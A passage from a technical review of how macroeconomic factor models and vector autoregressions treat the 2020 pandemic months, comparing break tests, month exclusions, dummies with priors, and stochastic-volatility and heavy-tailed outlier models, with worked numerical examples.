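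Koo and colleagues instead extract factors separately from the two periods, regress the later loadings on the earlier ones, and test Z and W individually. The test for W is valid even if the factors' variance changed, and the test for Z is valid even if the loadings changed. However, the test for Z rejects too often in short samples. With 200 periods and persistent factors, it rejected a true hypothesis about 22 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. Correcting for running two tests lowered the rate to 16 percent.

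They applied the method to 124 quarterly US series that end in 2019. Around 1984, when the US economy became much calmer, the total variance of the factors fell by more than 60 percent. Tests that allow only the loadings to change would have attributed the whole drop to the loadings. Around the 2008 crisis, the total variance stayed about the same, but the loadings changed for between 48 and 67 of the 124 series, depending on the number of factors.

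### Breaks near the end, and breaks that reverse

A change in 2020 is near the end of most samples, and it may have reversed within two or three years. This makes it hard to use tests that assume one break with plenty of data on each side.

| Test | If the break is near the end | If the old loadings later return |
|---|---|---|
| Breitung and Eickmeier | Few months determine the new loadings, so only large changes show up | Mixes the episode with the return to normal, and can reject because of the episode alone |
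| Chen and colleagues | A break that carries too little of the sum of squares adds no factor, and there is nothing to detect | A single-break version can reject or miss the episode; methods for several breaks also work in this regression |
| Han and Inoue | One extreme month can dominate the later variances | Compares averages over the whole later period, so it cannot show that the change ended |
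| Koo and colleagues | Needs enough data after the break to extract factors from that period alone | Needs a separate comparison for each break, with enough data in every period |

A search for an unknown break date also has to exclude a margin of observations at the end of the sample. With the 10 percent margin that Koo and colleagues used, a search of quarterly data from mid-1959 to the third quarter of 2026 excludes about the last 27 quarters, so it barely reaches the start of 2020.

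*Taxonomy and Estimation of Multiple Breakpoints in High-Dimensional Factor Models* (2025) extends the distinction between rotations and other changes to samples with several breaks, and gives a criterion for the number of breaks. If the pandemic's effects faded gradually, a test for smooth change may suit the data better. According to *A Robust Residual-Based Test for Structural Changes in Factor Models* (2024), such tests remain powerful against abrupt breaks.

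The most direct approach is to compare the loadings before the pandemic with those after it, leaving out the months in between. *When can weak latent factors be statistically inferred?* (2024) provides such a test for individual series. The two periods need not be adjacent, so an analyst can treat a crisis as a transition and exclude it. This suits the question about 2020 better than a test that groups together every month since March 2020.

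### Euro-area evidence for a break in 2020

In *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, Morico and Stauskas (2025) applied the test by Chen and colleagues to EA-MD-QD, a public panel of 118 euro-area series that starts in 2000. On quarterly data, the test rejected constant loadings at the 5 percent level in the first quarter of 2009 and the second quarter of 2020. They then counted the factors in each period and found one until the end of 2008, two from then until the first quarter of 2020, and three since.

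The rejection shows that the panel behaved differently from the second quarter of 2020 onward, but not that the loadings changed permanently. A burst of volatility or a temporary extra factor could also lead to rejection. The number of factors is slightly more informative. A change in loadings between two periods does not raise the number of factors within either period, so the rise from two to three suggests that a new factor was affecting the data, although another break during the recovery could also explain the rise.

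But this count is fragile and is based on at most twenty quarters. The same criterion selected only one factor for the full sample, although the true number of factors in the full sample cannot be smaller than the number in one of its parts. The Bai–Ng criterion selected seven.

### American evidence for a return to the old loadings

Stock and Watson asked whether the old loadings held again once the pandemic's effects had faded. For each of their 128 series, they compared loadings from January 1970 to February 2020 with those from March 2023 to September 2024, using Donald Andrews's 2003 test for breaks near the end of a sample. The test compares how badly the old coefficients fit the final months with how badly they fit earlier stretches of the same length, so it does not require normally distributed errors.

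The test rejected stability for five of the 128 series at the 5 percent level and for 11 at the 10 percent level. If no loading had changed, chance would produce about six and 13 rejections. Stock and Watson also saw no pattern in which series had rejections.

This is compatible with the euro-area result, even ignoring the differences between the two economies and panels. The euro-area test combines the lockdowns, the rebound and the later calm into one period, while the American test covers only the calm. In the restaurant example, the loading is 1.9 when estimated on all the months from March 2020, but 0.3 when estimated on the months from March 2023. If the disturbance was temporary, the first comparison should reject constant loadings and the second should not.

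The American test could also miss a lasting but moderate change, because 19 months contain little information. For example, a series might have a loading of 0.5 on a single factor of variance one, with the factor explaining a quarter of the series' variance. The standard error of a loading is roughly the standard deviation of the idiosyncratic component divided by the square root of the number of months. That gives 0.87/√19, or 0.20, for the later period and 0.04 for the 602 earlier months. A test at the 5 percent level then has an even chance of detecting a change of 0.40, which would take the loading from 0.5 to 0.9 or to 0.1. It would detect a change of 0.2 only about one time in six. With three factors, as in Stock and Watson's model, the same information is spread over three loadings.

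The 128 test results are more informative together than individually. If every loading had changed by 0.2, this rough calculation implies about 21 rejections at the 5 percent level, well above the five that Stock and Watson found. If only a quarter of the loadings had changed by that much, it implies about ten. Because the series are correlated, the number of rejections can vary a good deal by chance, so finding five does not clearly rule out an expected ten. The evidence therefore counts against a large, general change in the loadings, but moderate changes in some sectors remain possible.

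Research on the 2008 crisis is a reason for caution, because it suggests that early tests can miss changes that show up later. Stock and Watson's 2012 paper, with only a short sample after the crisis, found stable relations for most series. Koo and colleagues, with data to 2019, found changed loadings in roughly 40 to 55 percent of their series. The methods differ, so the longer sample may not explain the whole gap.

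More data will help with the pandemic too. By October 2026 there were 44 months of data after February 2023, enough for an even chance of detecting a change of 0.27 in the example above. An even chance of detecting a change of 0.2 requires about 82 months, which won't be available until the end of 2029.

The test also cannot detect a change that rescaled all the loadings together, even with more years of data. Stock and Watson compute the later factors from the old loadings, so such a change would look like a change in the factors. The behaviour of the factors therefore needs a separate check.

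### Did the factors themselves behave differently?

Stock and Watson compared the dynamics of their two main factors, one tied to employment growth and the other to consumer spending. They estimated a small vector autoregression for three periods, after removing the estimated effects of the Covid shock from the later data. The standard deviations of the remaining shocks were as follows:

| Period | Employment factor | Consumption factor |
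|---|---|---|
| January 1985 – February 2020 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| March 2020 – September 2024 | 0.43 | 1.24 |
| July 2021 – September 2024 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

The shocks to the consumption factor were far larger in the period that includes 2020 and early 2021. Stock and Watson link this increase to the three big rounds of government support. From July 2021, both kinds of shock were back to their earlier size. In a test that compared only the periods before and after March 2020, this temporary rise in volatility could have looked like a change in loadings.

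Three of the four responses (each factor's response to each of the two shocks) were similar before and after the break. The fourth, the consumption factor's response to its own shock, became less persistent. Stimulus payments could explain part of this, if households spent the money soon after it arrived and spending growth then fell back. But the lower persistence also appears in the sample that starts in July 2021, after the last round of cheques.

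That sample has only 39 months, and short samples bias estimates of persistence downward. For a single series, a standard approximation of this bias is (1 + 3ρ)/T, where ρ is the true persistence and T is the number of months. Here the bias is about 0.06 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.1 if ρ is 0.9. Some of the apparent change may therefore come from the short sample.

The loadings matter most for a nowcast, while persistence matters more for forecasts several months ahead. If the change is real, a model with the old dynamics will overstate how long surprises in consumer spending last. An analyst can check whether the model's forecasts since mid-2021 have been too high after good spending figures and too low after bad ones.

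## Leaving the pandemic months out of the estimation

If the pandemic was a temporary disturbance, the simplest remedy is to estimate the model without the months that distort it. The analyst can end the sample before March 2020, treat the pandemic months as missing, give each its own dummy variable, or shrink the coefficients on those dummies with a prior.

### Estimating the parameters and computing the factor

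An analyst working with a factor model uses the data twice, first to estimate the parameters (the loadings, the matrix A and the variances) and then to compute the factor and the forecast with those parameters. An analyst who "leaves out 2020" may have dropped it from the first step only, or from both.

Dropping months from the second step has a cost that grows with the length of the gap. The Kalman filter then keeps its own prediction, so for a single factor with persistence 0.9 the estimate after k skipped months is

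Fₜ₊ₖ = 0.9ᵏ Fₜ

Suppose a factor with a monthly autoregressive coefficient of 0.9 stood one standard deviation above its average in February 2020, and the filter skipped March to December. The estimate for December would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, standard deviations above average, so the model would have shown above-average growth throughout the collapse. The estimate would also be very imprecise, because the variance of its error would have risen to at least 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, of the factor's ordinary variance.

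By default, the filter's own fading prediction replaces the dropped data, but outside forecasts may be better. *Designing a Nowcasting Model for GDP Growth* (van Rooijen, van Dijk and de Winter, 2025) compares a factor model for Dutch GDP with the average forecast of private-sector economists from 2013 to 2023. For quarters that had just ended, the economists' errors were about a third smaller, but this was because of the Covid crisis. The model was more accurate in normal conditions.

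The gap matters much less once it is over, because a single month of new data in a large panel almost determines the factor. A nowcast made in 2026 therefore hardly depends on whether the filter skipped 2020.

Running the model on the pandemic data causes a different problem, even if the parameters are right. In the earlier four-series example, the analyst can estimate a month's factor by regressing the four values on their known loadings. Suppose the true factor is −19 and employment, production and unemployment claims respond exactly as their loadings imply, but restaurant spending falls by 40 standard deviations instead of 5.7. The regression then gives a factor of −25.5. This estimate includes part of the collapse specific to restaurants, which the model will project forward as if it were an ordinary recession.

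### Ending the sample before March 2020

Schorfheide and Song (2021), in *Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic*, left the pandemic months out of the estimation while the pandemic was going on. Their model is a vector autoregression, but it uses the Kalman filter to combine monthly and quarterly data, as factor models do. It has eight monthly and three quarterly US series, six monthly lags and data starting in 1964. They ended the estimation sample in January 2020, ran the filter up to each forecast date, and published a forecast at the end of every month from April 2020 to August 2021. They made no other changes to the model.

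The first forecasts were bad. At the end of April, when most of the monthly data ran only through March, the model predicted that GDP would fall by 2.8 percent in the second quarter (not annualised) and that unemployment would average 5.2 percent. GDP actually fell by 9.4 percent, and unemployment averaged 13.1 percent. The median GDP forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that the Philadelphia Fed runs, was much closer.

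A month later, with the April data included, the model erred in the other direction. It could fit those data only with enormous shocks, and because the effects of past shocks had lasted, it predicted that GDP would stay 15 to 20 percent below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, with unemployment above 13 percent. Within that period, GDP returned to its December 2019 level and unemployment fell below 6 percent.

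The forecasts were good from July 2020 onward. Those made in the second half of 2020 predicted GDP and industrial production over the following year accurately, and more accurately than the professional forecasters did. However, unemployment fell faster than the July forecast's 90 percent band allowed, and neither the model nor the professionals predicted the rise in inflation in 2021. Schorfheide and Song judged accuracy from charts because seventeen forecast dates are too few for summary statistics.

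The May and July forecasts used parameters estimated on the same sample. Only the data in the filter changed, and by July they included the start of the rebound. Ending the sample early keeps the pandemic months from distorting the parameters, but it does not improve a forecast made in the middle of the shock.

Re-estimating the model on all available data made the May 2020 forecasts worse. The median forecast had GDP ending the year more than 40 percent below its December 2019 level, compared with about 20 percent below for the model with the early cut-off.

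Reichlin (2025) provides evidence over a longer period in *Recovering from Covid by Stock and Watson Discussion*, her published comment on their paper. She used a nowcast of US GDP by the firm Now-Casting Economics to check whether the pandemic had left lasting changes. The model keeps its pre-Covid parameters, while the Kalman filter takes in new data as they appear. She measures the root mean squared forecast error (RMSFE), the square root of the average squared error, over the latest four quarters. It jumped at the start of the recession, fell quickly by the end of 2021 and was back at its pre-Covid level by the end of 2023. She concludes that one can think of Covid as a dummy variable that does not affect how well the old model works.

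The fast decline in 2021 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the errors for the second and third quarters of 2020 drop out of a four-quarter window by the third quarter of 2021, however well the model is working. The return to normal in 2023 is more informative, because by then the window held only recent quarters. It also suggests that some errors in 2022 were still larger than usual. The comment does not compare the nowcast with a re-estimated version, so it shows that the old parameters were good enough but not whether they were the best available.

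Keeping parameters estimated before the pandemic sacrifices little precision when the series is long. A sample from January 1970 to February 2020 has 602 months, and adding the 76 months from July 2020 to October 2026 would reduce standard errors by only about 6 percent. For a series that starts in January 2015, the same 76 months would reduce them by a third. The greater risk of keeping the old parameters for long is that the economy drifts away from them, for example through slower trend growth, and a model with a fixed sample cannot adapt.

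The best choice of model can also change over time. In the Dutch study, the best of 360 specifications had three factors, but this result came mostly from the period since Covid. Before the pandemic, a third factor improved only the estimates for quarters that had just ended. A central bank that had chosen one factor in 2019 would have had reason to reconsider. However, van Rooijen and colleagues estimated every model on ten-year windows that eventually included 2020, so some of the extra factors may be fitting the pandemic itself.

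### Treating the months as missing

The analyst can omit the pandemic months and estimate the model on the data from before and after them, rather than ending the sample in early 2020. With principal components, this means computing the correlation matrix without those months. With the Kalman filter, it means skipping the correction in those months while estimating the parameters. The analyst can then fix the parameters, restore the omitted data and run the filter again to compute the factor.

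Schorfheide and Song recommend dropping March to June 2020 and keeping everything since, now that there are usable data after the shock. They compared this with the early cut-off and with the full sample in forecasts from January and July 2021. All three gave very similar median forecasts for GDP, unemployment and inflation. The bands around the forecasts were widest with the full sample and narrowest with the early cut-off. Dropping the four months gave bands only slightly wider than the early cut-off did.

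The Philadelphia Fed has left pandemic months out of the estimation of its state coincident indexes in two ways. Each year it estimates the weights that determine how an index responds to its input series, and each month it applies those weights to new data. In April 2021 it restricted the annual estimation to 1978–2019. In March 2024 it extended the sample to January 2024 and treated all of 2020 as missing, which raised the number of usable months from 504 to 541. The bank said it wanted to keep out an extreme, idiosyncratic shock and preserve each state's historical business cycle characteristics.

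The Philadelphia Fed excludes the pandemic months only when estimating the weights, and the indexes themselves still cover 2020. According to the bank, the monthly updates "include all observations", and its 2021 notice had already made the same distinction. This is visible in the bank's national index, which gets the same treatment. Its 2020 trough is deeper than that of the version Artemova and colleagues built with a method that excludes no months but gives less weight to extreme ones.

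Narrower bands are an improvement only if they don't understate the uncertainty. In the invented series of 720 ordinary months followed by one at −19, a normal distribution estimated without the last month puts the chance of a value that low at about 10⁻⁸⁰, even though one has just occurred. Including the month raises the standard deviation only from 1 to 1.22, so −19 is still more than fifteen standard deviations from the mean, and the bands become 22 percent too wide for ordinary months. The economists Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri, whom Reichlin quotes, accept dropping the months for estimating parameters but warn that for forecasting it "vastly underestimates uncertainty".

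### A dummy variable for each month

If every series in a factor model has its own dummy variable for April 2020, equal to one in that month and zero otherwise, the dummies fit that month's data perfectly. The data then have no effect on the estimated loadings or factor, so the result is the same as treating the month as missing.

In a vector autoregression the two treatments differ. The dummy absorbs the shock of April 2020, but the actual April figure still enters the equations for later months as a past value. The invented series, with its true persistence of 0.9, shows why this matters when a rebound to +5 follows the collapse:

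| Months with a dummy | Estimated persistence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| The collapse (−19) | 0.50 |
| The collapse and the rebound (+5) | 0.87 |
| The collapse, the rebound and the month after | 0.90 |

A dummy for the month of the collapse alone does not help, because the distortion comes from the following month, when −19 is the lagged value. Removing an extreme month completely takes a dummy for that month and one for each later month in which it appears as a lag. With six lags, removing four consecutive months takes ten dummies.

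Dummies are also useful because each one estimates how far a series departed from what the model would have predicted that month. Treating the month as missing gives no such estimate unless the analyst computes it separately.

### Shrinking the dummies with a prior

An unrestricted dummy discards all the information in a month about how the series respond to their past values. A middle course is to keep the dummies but make large ones costly. Cascaldi-Garcia (2023), in *Pandemic Priors*, does this in a Bayesian vector autoregression, which combines the data with a prior, an initial assumption about the coefficients. His starting point is the Minnesota prior, a standard choice under which each series follows a random walk unless the data indicate otherwise. To this he adds a dummy for each pandemic month:

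Yₜ = c + Σⱼ dⱼ · 1(t = j) + A₁Yₜ₋₁ + … + AₚYₜ₋ₚ + uₜ

Yₜ is the list of series in month t, c holds the intercepts, and dⱼ holds one dummy coefficient per series for pandemic month j. The term 1(t = j) is one in month j and zero otherwise. The prior centres each dummy coefficient on zero with a standard deviation of σ/ϕ, where σ is the usual size of the shocks to that series and the analyst chooses ϕ.

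It is easy to work out what ϕ does. Suppose that, with the other coefficients given, a pandemic month leaves an unexplained residual r. The best dummy minimises (r − d)² + ϕ²d², so d = r/(1 + ϕ²). What remains in the sum of squares is r² times

ϕ²/(1 + ϕ²)

and this fraction is the weight of the pandemic month relative to an ordinary one.

| ϕ | Prior standard deviation of a dummy, in usual shocks | Weight of a pandemic month |
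|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.0001% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.25% |
| 0.075 | 13 | 0.56% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 96% |

The method is equivalent to unrestricted dummies near the top of the table and to ignoring the pandemic near the bottom. Cascaldi-Garcia tries 18 values of ϕ and keeps the one with the highest marginal likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the model when the coefficients are averaged over their prior.

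He first tested the method on simulated data, where the true coefficients are known. The simulation has four series and 600 periods. In period 501, large shocks hit all four series at once, with sizes from 5 to 20 standard deviations and persistence from 0.3 to 0.9. With the ordinary Minnesota prior, the true coefficient for the worst-hit series lay outside the estimated range of plausible values. With dummies for 24 periods and the best ϕ, 0.075, the range included the true coefficient for all four series. With ϕ at 0.001, which effectively discards all the data from those periods, the true coefficient for the worst-hit series was barely inside the range.

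The US application uses eight monthly series from January 1975 to December 2022, with twelve lags and a dummy for each month from March to August 2020, about 1 percent of the sample. Without the dummies, a rise in the excess bond premium (the part of corporate borrowing costs that default risk does not explain) lowers employment by 0.15 percent within two months, whereas with them the same fall takes about nine months. In December 2022, the model without dummies predicted that unemployment would rise to about 4.5 percent by the end of 2023, and the model with dummies predicted about 4 percent. The actual rate was below 4 percent, though one forecast is weak evidence. Results for series that the pandemic disturbed less, such as share prices and consumer prices, were nearly the same with or without the dummies.

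The best ϕ for the US data was 0.05. Cascaldi-Garcia concludes from this that the optimal treatment discounts most, but not all, of the signal from the pandemic. It in fact discounts nearly all of it, since the weight is only 0.25%. A month with a shock of 19 standard deviations then adds 361 × 0.0025, or 0.9, to the sum of squares, about as much as an ordinary month.

It is also doubtful that this optimum measures how much information the pandemic months contain about the economy. Averaged over its prior, a dummy with ϕ = 0.05 is the same as a shock about twenty times the usual size. The marginal likelihood is highest when this assumed size roughly matches the size of the shocks that occurred. It is lower at ϕ = 0.001 largely because shocks of a thousand standard deviations did not happen. Shocks of around twenty standard deviations would therefore produce an optimum of 0.05 even if those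 months contained no useful information about the coefficients.

The choice between shrinking and dropping seems to matter little. Cascaldi-Garcia applied Schorfheide and Song's four-month exclusion to the same US data and got estimated responses very similar to those from his own method. Both sets of responses were far from those of the untreated model.

### Which months to leave out

All these treatments require a list of months, and no two of the lists below agree.

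| Source | Months left out or given a dummy |
|---|---|
| Schorfheide and Song | March–June 2020 |
| Cascaldi-Garcia | March–August 2020 |
| Linzenich and Meunier | February–September 2020 |
| Philadelphia Fed | January–December 2020 |

The third list comes from a set of nowcasting programs for economists at the European Central Bank. Linzenich and Meunier, in *Nowcasting made easier*, chose February to September because Covid cases were prevalent and most of the outliers fell in those months. Their programs can instead add dummies for the second and third quarters of 2020, or correct outliers one by one with a rule based on each series' usual spread. Linzenich and Meunier regard the choice as mostly empirical, so the programs try each option and compare how accurately each forecasts the period after the pandemic.

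The choice of window can be tested formally. Cascaldi-Garcia slides a six-month window through the US sample and tests, at each position, whether the data favour nearly unrestricted dummies (ϕ = 0.001) over almost none (ϕ = 5). They do so only for the six windows that contain April 2020, which begin between November 2019 and April 2020, and most strongly for the one that begins in March. The test clearly identifies April as exceptional, but it gives little guidance on whether to end the window in June, August or December.

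Stock and Watson find that the unusual dynamics largely disappeared only by late 2022, which suggests a later end to the exclusion than in any of these lists. An exclusion that ends in June 2020 keeps two and a half years in which spending on goods and services was still unusual. This may be harmless in a model of a few national totals, where the months after the summer of 2020 were not extreme enough to dominate the estimates. It is less likely to be harmless in a panel with a lot of sectoral detail, where many moderately unusual months can add up to a spurious factor.

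An analyst can check how much the end date of the exclusion matters by extending the exclusion one month at a time and re-estimating the model at each step. If the loadings and the persistence settle after a few months, the exact end date is unimportant. If they keep changing as the exclusion extends into 2021 and 2022, the problem extends beyond a few extreme months, and excluding more months would discard much of the new evidence that the analyst wanted to include.

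## Letting the size of the shocks change

An analyst who leaves months out of the estimation has to choose which ones, and the resulting model makes forecasts as if nothing like 2020 could happen again. The analyst can instead keep every month and let the volatility, the typical size of the shocks, change over time. Months with very large shocks then carry little weight in the estimates, and forecasts made soon after such months have wider intervals.

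### One scale for all shocks

Lenza and Primiceri (2020), in *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020*, made a small change to a standard vector autoregression:

yₜ = c + B₁yₜ₋₁ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ + sₜεₜ

Here yₜ is the list of series in month t, εₜ is the list of shocks, whose covariance matrix Σ is constant, and sₜ is a single number that multiplies all the shocks in that month. The scale sₜ equals one until February 2020. March, April and May 2020 each have their own scale, with no restriction linking them. After that the scale decays towards one, so that j months after May it is

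1 + (s_May − 1)ρʲ

With ρ = 0.8, a scale of 5 is still 1 + 4 × 0.8⁶, or about 2, after six months.

Once the scales are known, the analyst can divide both sides of the equation by sₜ, which leaves shocks of constant size, and apply any ordinary method to the divided data. Least squares then minimises the sum of (residual/sₜ)², so a month with a scale of 10 gets one hundredth of the weight of a month with a scale of one. Setting every scale to one gives the untreated model, and giving a month an infinite scale is the same as dropping it.

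The scales themselves come from the size of the residuals. If uₜ is the list of residuals for n series in one month, the log-likelihood of that month is, up to a constant,

−n ln sₜ − uₜ′Σ⁻¹uₜ / (2sₜ²)

A larger scale makes big residuals more likely, but the first term penalizes it. Given the other parameters, the best compromise is sₜ² = uₜ′Σ⁻¹uₜ/n. If the shocks to different series are uncorrelated, this is the average squared residual after dividing each residual by its usual standard deviation.

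Lenza and Primiceri used monthly US data from December 1988 to May 2020 on unemployment, employment, real consumption, real consumption of services and three price indices, with 13 lags. The most likely scales imply very low weights for all three pandemic months:

| Month in 2020 | Most likely scale, approximately | Weight relative to an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|
| March | 17 | 0.35% |
| April | 70 | 0.02% |
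| May | 20 | 0.25% |

Together, the three months have less than a hundredth of the weight of one ordinary month, so the estimated responses to an unexpected rise in unemployment were very similar to those from a sample without these months. When Lenza and Primiceri gave the three months full weight, the responses exploded. The model also relied much less on its Minnesota prior, because the coefficients had to move a long way to fit the spring of 2020.

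### Wider forecast intervals

The choice between scaling the months and dropping them matters far more for forecasts. A forecast interval depends on the size of future shocks, and in this model they stay large for some time. For one series with persistence 0.9 and ordinary shocks of size one, the variance of the forecast error h months ahead is

Σ 0.9²⁽ʰ⁻ᵏ⁾ sₖ²,  summed over k = 1, …, h

where sₖ is the scale k months from now. Suppose the last observed month is May 2020, with a scale of 20, and ρ is 0.8. The intervals are then wider than those of a model with constant volatility by these multiples:

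| Months ahead | Width relative to constant volatility |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 |
| 6 | 9.7 |
| 12 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 1.9 |

Lenza and Primiceri used both treatments to forecast employment, consumption and prices, given a path for unemployment. The path came from the June 2020 Blue Chip survey of private forecasters, who expected a rate of 9 percent at the end of 2020 and 7 percent at the end of 2021. The two sets of forecasts were broadly similar, but dropping the months gave much narrower intervals, especially for consumption over the first few months. The version with changing scales also predicted a faster rebound in consumption.

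Their warning that dropping the months "vastly underestimates uncertainty" in forecasts is based on this comparison. The journal version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), has "may underestimate" instead. The weaker wording fits the original evidence better, because the width of those intervals came largely from an assumption about ρ. With no data after May 2020, the estimate of ρ reproduced its prior, which peaked at 0.8. Starting from 20 in May, the scale in November 2020 would be 1.3 if ρ were 0.5, 6 if it were 0.8 and 15 if it were 0.95.

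An analyst today can estimate ρ using data from the months since. But the formula only lets the scale fall after May, so it cannot fit a later burst of large shocks. Lenza and Primiceri warned that a second wave of the epidemic might require an extension.

### Why ordinary stochastic volatility turns a spike into a lasting rise

The method above works because everyone knows when the pandemic started. Stochastic volatility needs no such date. In its usual form, the variance λₜ of a shock follows

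ln λₜ = ln λₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where eₜ is a random change with a mean of zero. This suited the data before 2020, when volatility mostly drifted, as in the long calm that began in the mid-1980s.

This equation fits sudden jumps poorly. Suppose ln λ typically changes by 0.2 a month (an invented figure). For the standard deviation of the shocks to rise by a factor of 17, as in March 2020, ln λ must rise by 2 × ln 17, or 5.7, which is 28 times the typical change. The estimate is therefore likely to rise by too little, or to start rising before the event and fall too slowly after it.

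The model handles the months after a shock less well. Since eₜ averages zero, the best prediction of ln λ for every future month is its latest value. If volatility rises sixfold in April, the model projects that level for May, December and the following year. A brief spike therefore produces very wide forecast intervals at every horizon.

Carriero, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing COVID-19 Outliers in BVARs with Stochastic Volatility*, solve this by adding an outlier state. Leaving aside the links between series, each shock becomes

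√λₜ × oₜ × εₜ

The outlier state oₜ equals 1 in most months, but with a small probability it takes a value between 2 and 20, all equally likely. Each series has its own outlier state, and an outlier this month does not make one next month more likely. The outlier state can therefore capture a brief spike without affecting later months, while λₜ captures slow changes.

One enormous shock followed by ordinary ones suggests an outlier, whereas a run of large shocks suggests higher volatility. In the middle of a crisis it is too early to tell the two apart, so the prior matters. Carriero and colleagues assume that each series has a large outlier about once every four years. Their preferred version lowers this to once every ten years and adds heavy-tailed errors to handle smaller, more frequent outliers.

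They estimated several models on 16 monthly US series starting in March 1959. For payroll growth, measured at an annual rate, all the models put volatility below 10 before the pandemic. The estimates for April 2020 then differed widely:

| Model | Total volatility | Part projected into the future |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stochastic volatility | about 60 | about 60 |
| With outlier states and heavy tails | about 90 | about 12 |
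| Ordinary, with extreme values treated as missing | about 8 | about 8 |

With data through September, the ordinary model still estimated volatility near 20. The model with outlier states estimated a larger spike in April but carried much less of it into its forecasts.

The point forecasts depended mainly on whether volatility could change at all. With data through April 2020, the model with constant volatility predicted payroll growth of −136 percent at an annual rate in May, compared with −17.8 percent under ordinary stochastic volatility and −20.1 percent under the preferred version. Payrolls grew in May, which none of the models predicted. The outlier states improved the forecast intervals, making them much narrower than under ordinary stochastic volatility, though still wider than before the pandemic.

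Carriero and colleagues then compared the models by the probability density that each had assigned, a month ahead, to what actually happened. They took logarithms and added them up. The table gives the difference from ordinary stochastic volatility, so a positive number is better:

| Model | March 2020 – February 2021 | Part from July 2020 onward | 1985–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | −8,167 | −618 | −385 |
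| Extreme values treated as missing | −740 | −66 | −7 |
| Outlier states | 233 | −1 | −10 |
| Outlier states and heavy tails | 225 | 3 | −42 |

The outlier models gained almost all their advantage in the first four months. In the calm years from 1985 to 2007, they did slightly worse than the ordinary model. Treating extreme values as missing led to heavy losses. These losses are better evidence for Lenza and Primiceri's warning than the width of their own intervals, because this comparison uses actual outcomes. A model that leaves extreme values out of its volatility estimates assigns almost no probability to the next one.

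The extra features also made little difference to point accuracy in forecasts over a longer period, from 1975 to 2017. Two years ahead, the preferred version was up to 15 percent better than the ordinary model on a measure that compares the whole forecast distribution with the outcome. The largest gain was for real income, the series with the most outliers.

Down-weighting also kept the coefficients steady. When Carriero and colleagues re-estimated the models as data arrived from January 2020 to March 2021, most coefficients hardly changed unless the model held volatility constant. But as when the sample ends early, stable coefficients do not fix a forecast that starts from April 2020.

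### Heavy tails in a factor model

A factor model has two kinds of shocks whose size can change, those to the factors and those to the individual series. Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella (2021), in *Advances in Nowcasting Economic Activity*, let both change in a model with one factor and 29 US series. For a series measured in growth rates, the equation is

Δ(yᵢₜ − oᵢₜ) = cᵢₜ + λᵢ₀fₜ + λᵢ₁fₜ₋₁ + uᵢₜ

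Δ is the change from the month before, and uᵢₜ is the idiosyncratic component. The average growth rate cᵢₜ drifts slowly for GDP and consumption and is constant for the other series. Each series responds to the factor in the current month and the month before, so some can lead the cycle and others lag it. The shocks to the factor and to each idiosyncratic component have stochastic volatility.

The outlier oᵢₜ follows Student's t distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails. A parameter called the degrees of freedom determines how heavy they are, and lower values make extreme outliers more likely. The outlier affects the level of the series for one month. A strike, for example, lowers production and then ends, so growth is very low in one month and very high in the next.

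Heavy tails change how the factor responds to news. With normal shocks, a surprise twice as large always moves the factor twice as much. In the model by Antolin-Diaz and colleagues, the weight on a surprise e is roughly

w = λP / (λ²P + σ² + δσₒ²),  where δ = (e²/σₒ² + ν)/(ν + 1)

P is the uncertainty about the factor (a variance), λ is the loading, σ² is the variance of ordinary noise in the series, σₒ is the scale of its outliers and ν is the degrees of freedom. A larger surprise raises δ and so lowers the weight. Setting ν = 3 and everything else to one gives these changes in the factor:

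| Surprise | Change in the factor, normal shocks | Change in the factor, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 3.33 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 6.67 | 0.19 |

With heavy tails, a surprise of 20 moves the factor less than a surprise of 1, because a single observation that far from its prediction probably reflects a one-off event specific to that series.

This would be a mistake in a real collapse, when many series fall together. The model allows for that case by raising the volatility of the factor when large errors appear across many series. If that raises P from 1 to 100 in the example, the surprise of 10 moves the factor by 7.9 instead of 0.36.

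Antolin-Diaz and colleagues tested the model by producing a nowcast of US GDP growth for every day from 2000 to 2019 on which new data came out, using only the figures available that day. Adding one feature at a time shows where the improvement came from. These results are for nowcasts on the last day of the quarter:

| Model | RMSE, percentage points | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
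| GDP growth predicted from its own last value | 2.1 | −2.34 |
| Basic factor model | 2.0 | −2.14 |
| Drifting trend and changing volatility added | 1.8 | −1.98 |
| Different leads and lags added | 1.5 | −1.83 |
| Heavy tails added | 1.5 | −1.81 |

The trend, the changing volatility, and the leads and lags account for nearly all of the gain. Heavy tails add very little on average, although they prevent some large daily revisions that would later reverse.

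In the middle of the quarter, the full model's error was 17 percent smaller than the New York Fed's original nowcast's. The full model was more accurate than 80 percent of the individual economists in the Survey of Professional Forecasters and about as accurate as their median forecast. Its intervals were also better calibrated than the basic model's. Outcomes should fall outside a 68 percent interval 32 percent of the time. They did so 34 percent of the time for the full model and 21 percent for the basic one, whose intervals were too wide in calm years.

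Heavy tails became much more important in 2020, when the April rise in new unemployment claims was 332 times the standard deviation of the previous 35 years. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues had fixed their specification before the end of 2019, so they could not have adapted it to the pandemic. When they tried to estimate a basic model with normal shocks on the 2020 data, the results were unstable and the estimation often failed to converge.

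Retail sales show what the outlier term does. They fell by about 20 percent in April 2020. On 15 June, the day before the May figure came out, the full model attributed much of the fall to a temporary outlier in the level and predicted a strong rebound. Without the outlier term, the model could explain the fall only by a large and lasting rise in the volatility of retail sales. It predicted a weaker recovery with very wide intervals, and its forecast was less accurate.

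The leads and lags also helped. On 1 June 2020, the full model predicted a deep fall in GDP followed by a quick but partial recovery, which is roughly what happened. A version in which all series respond to the factor with the same timing predicted a shallower but longer recession, like that of 2008–2009, because the business surveys dominated its factor.

### The New York Fed's rebuilt nowcast

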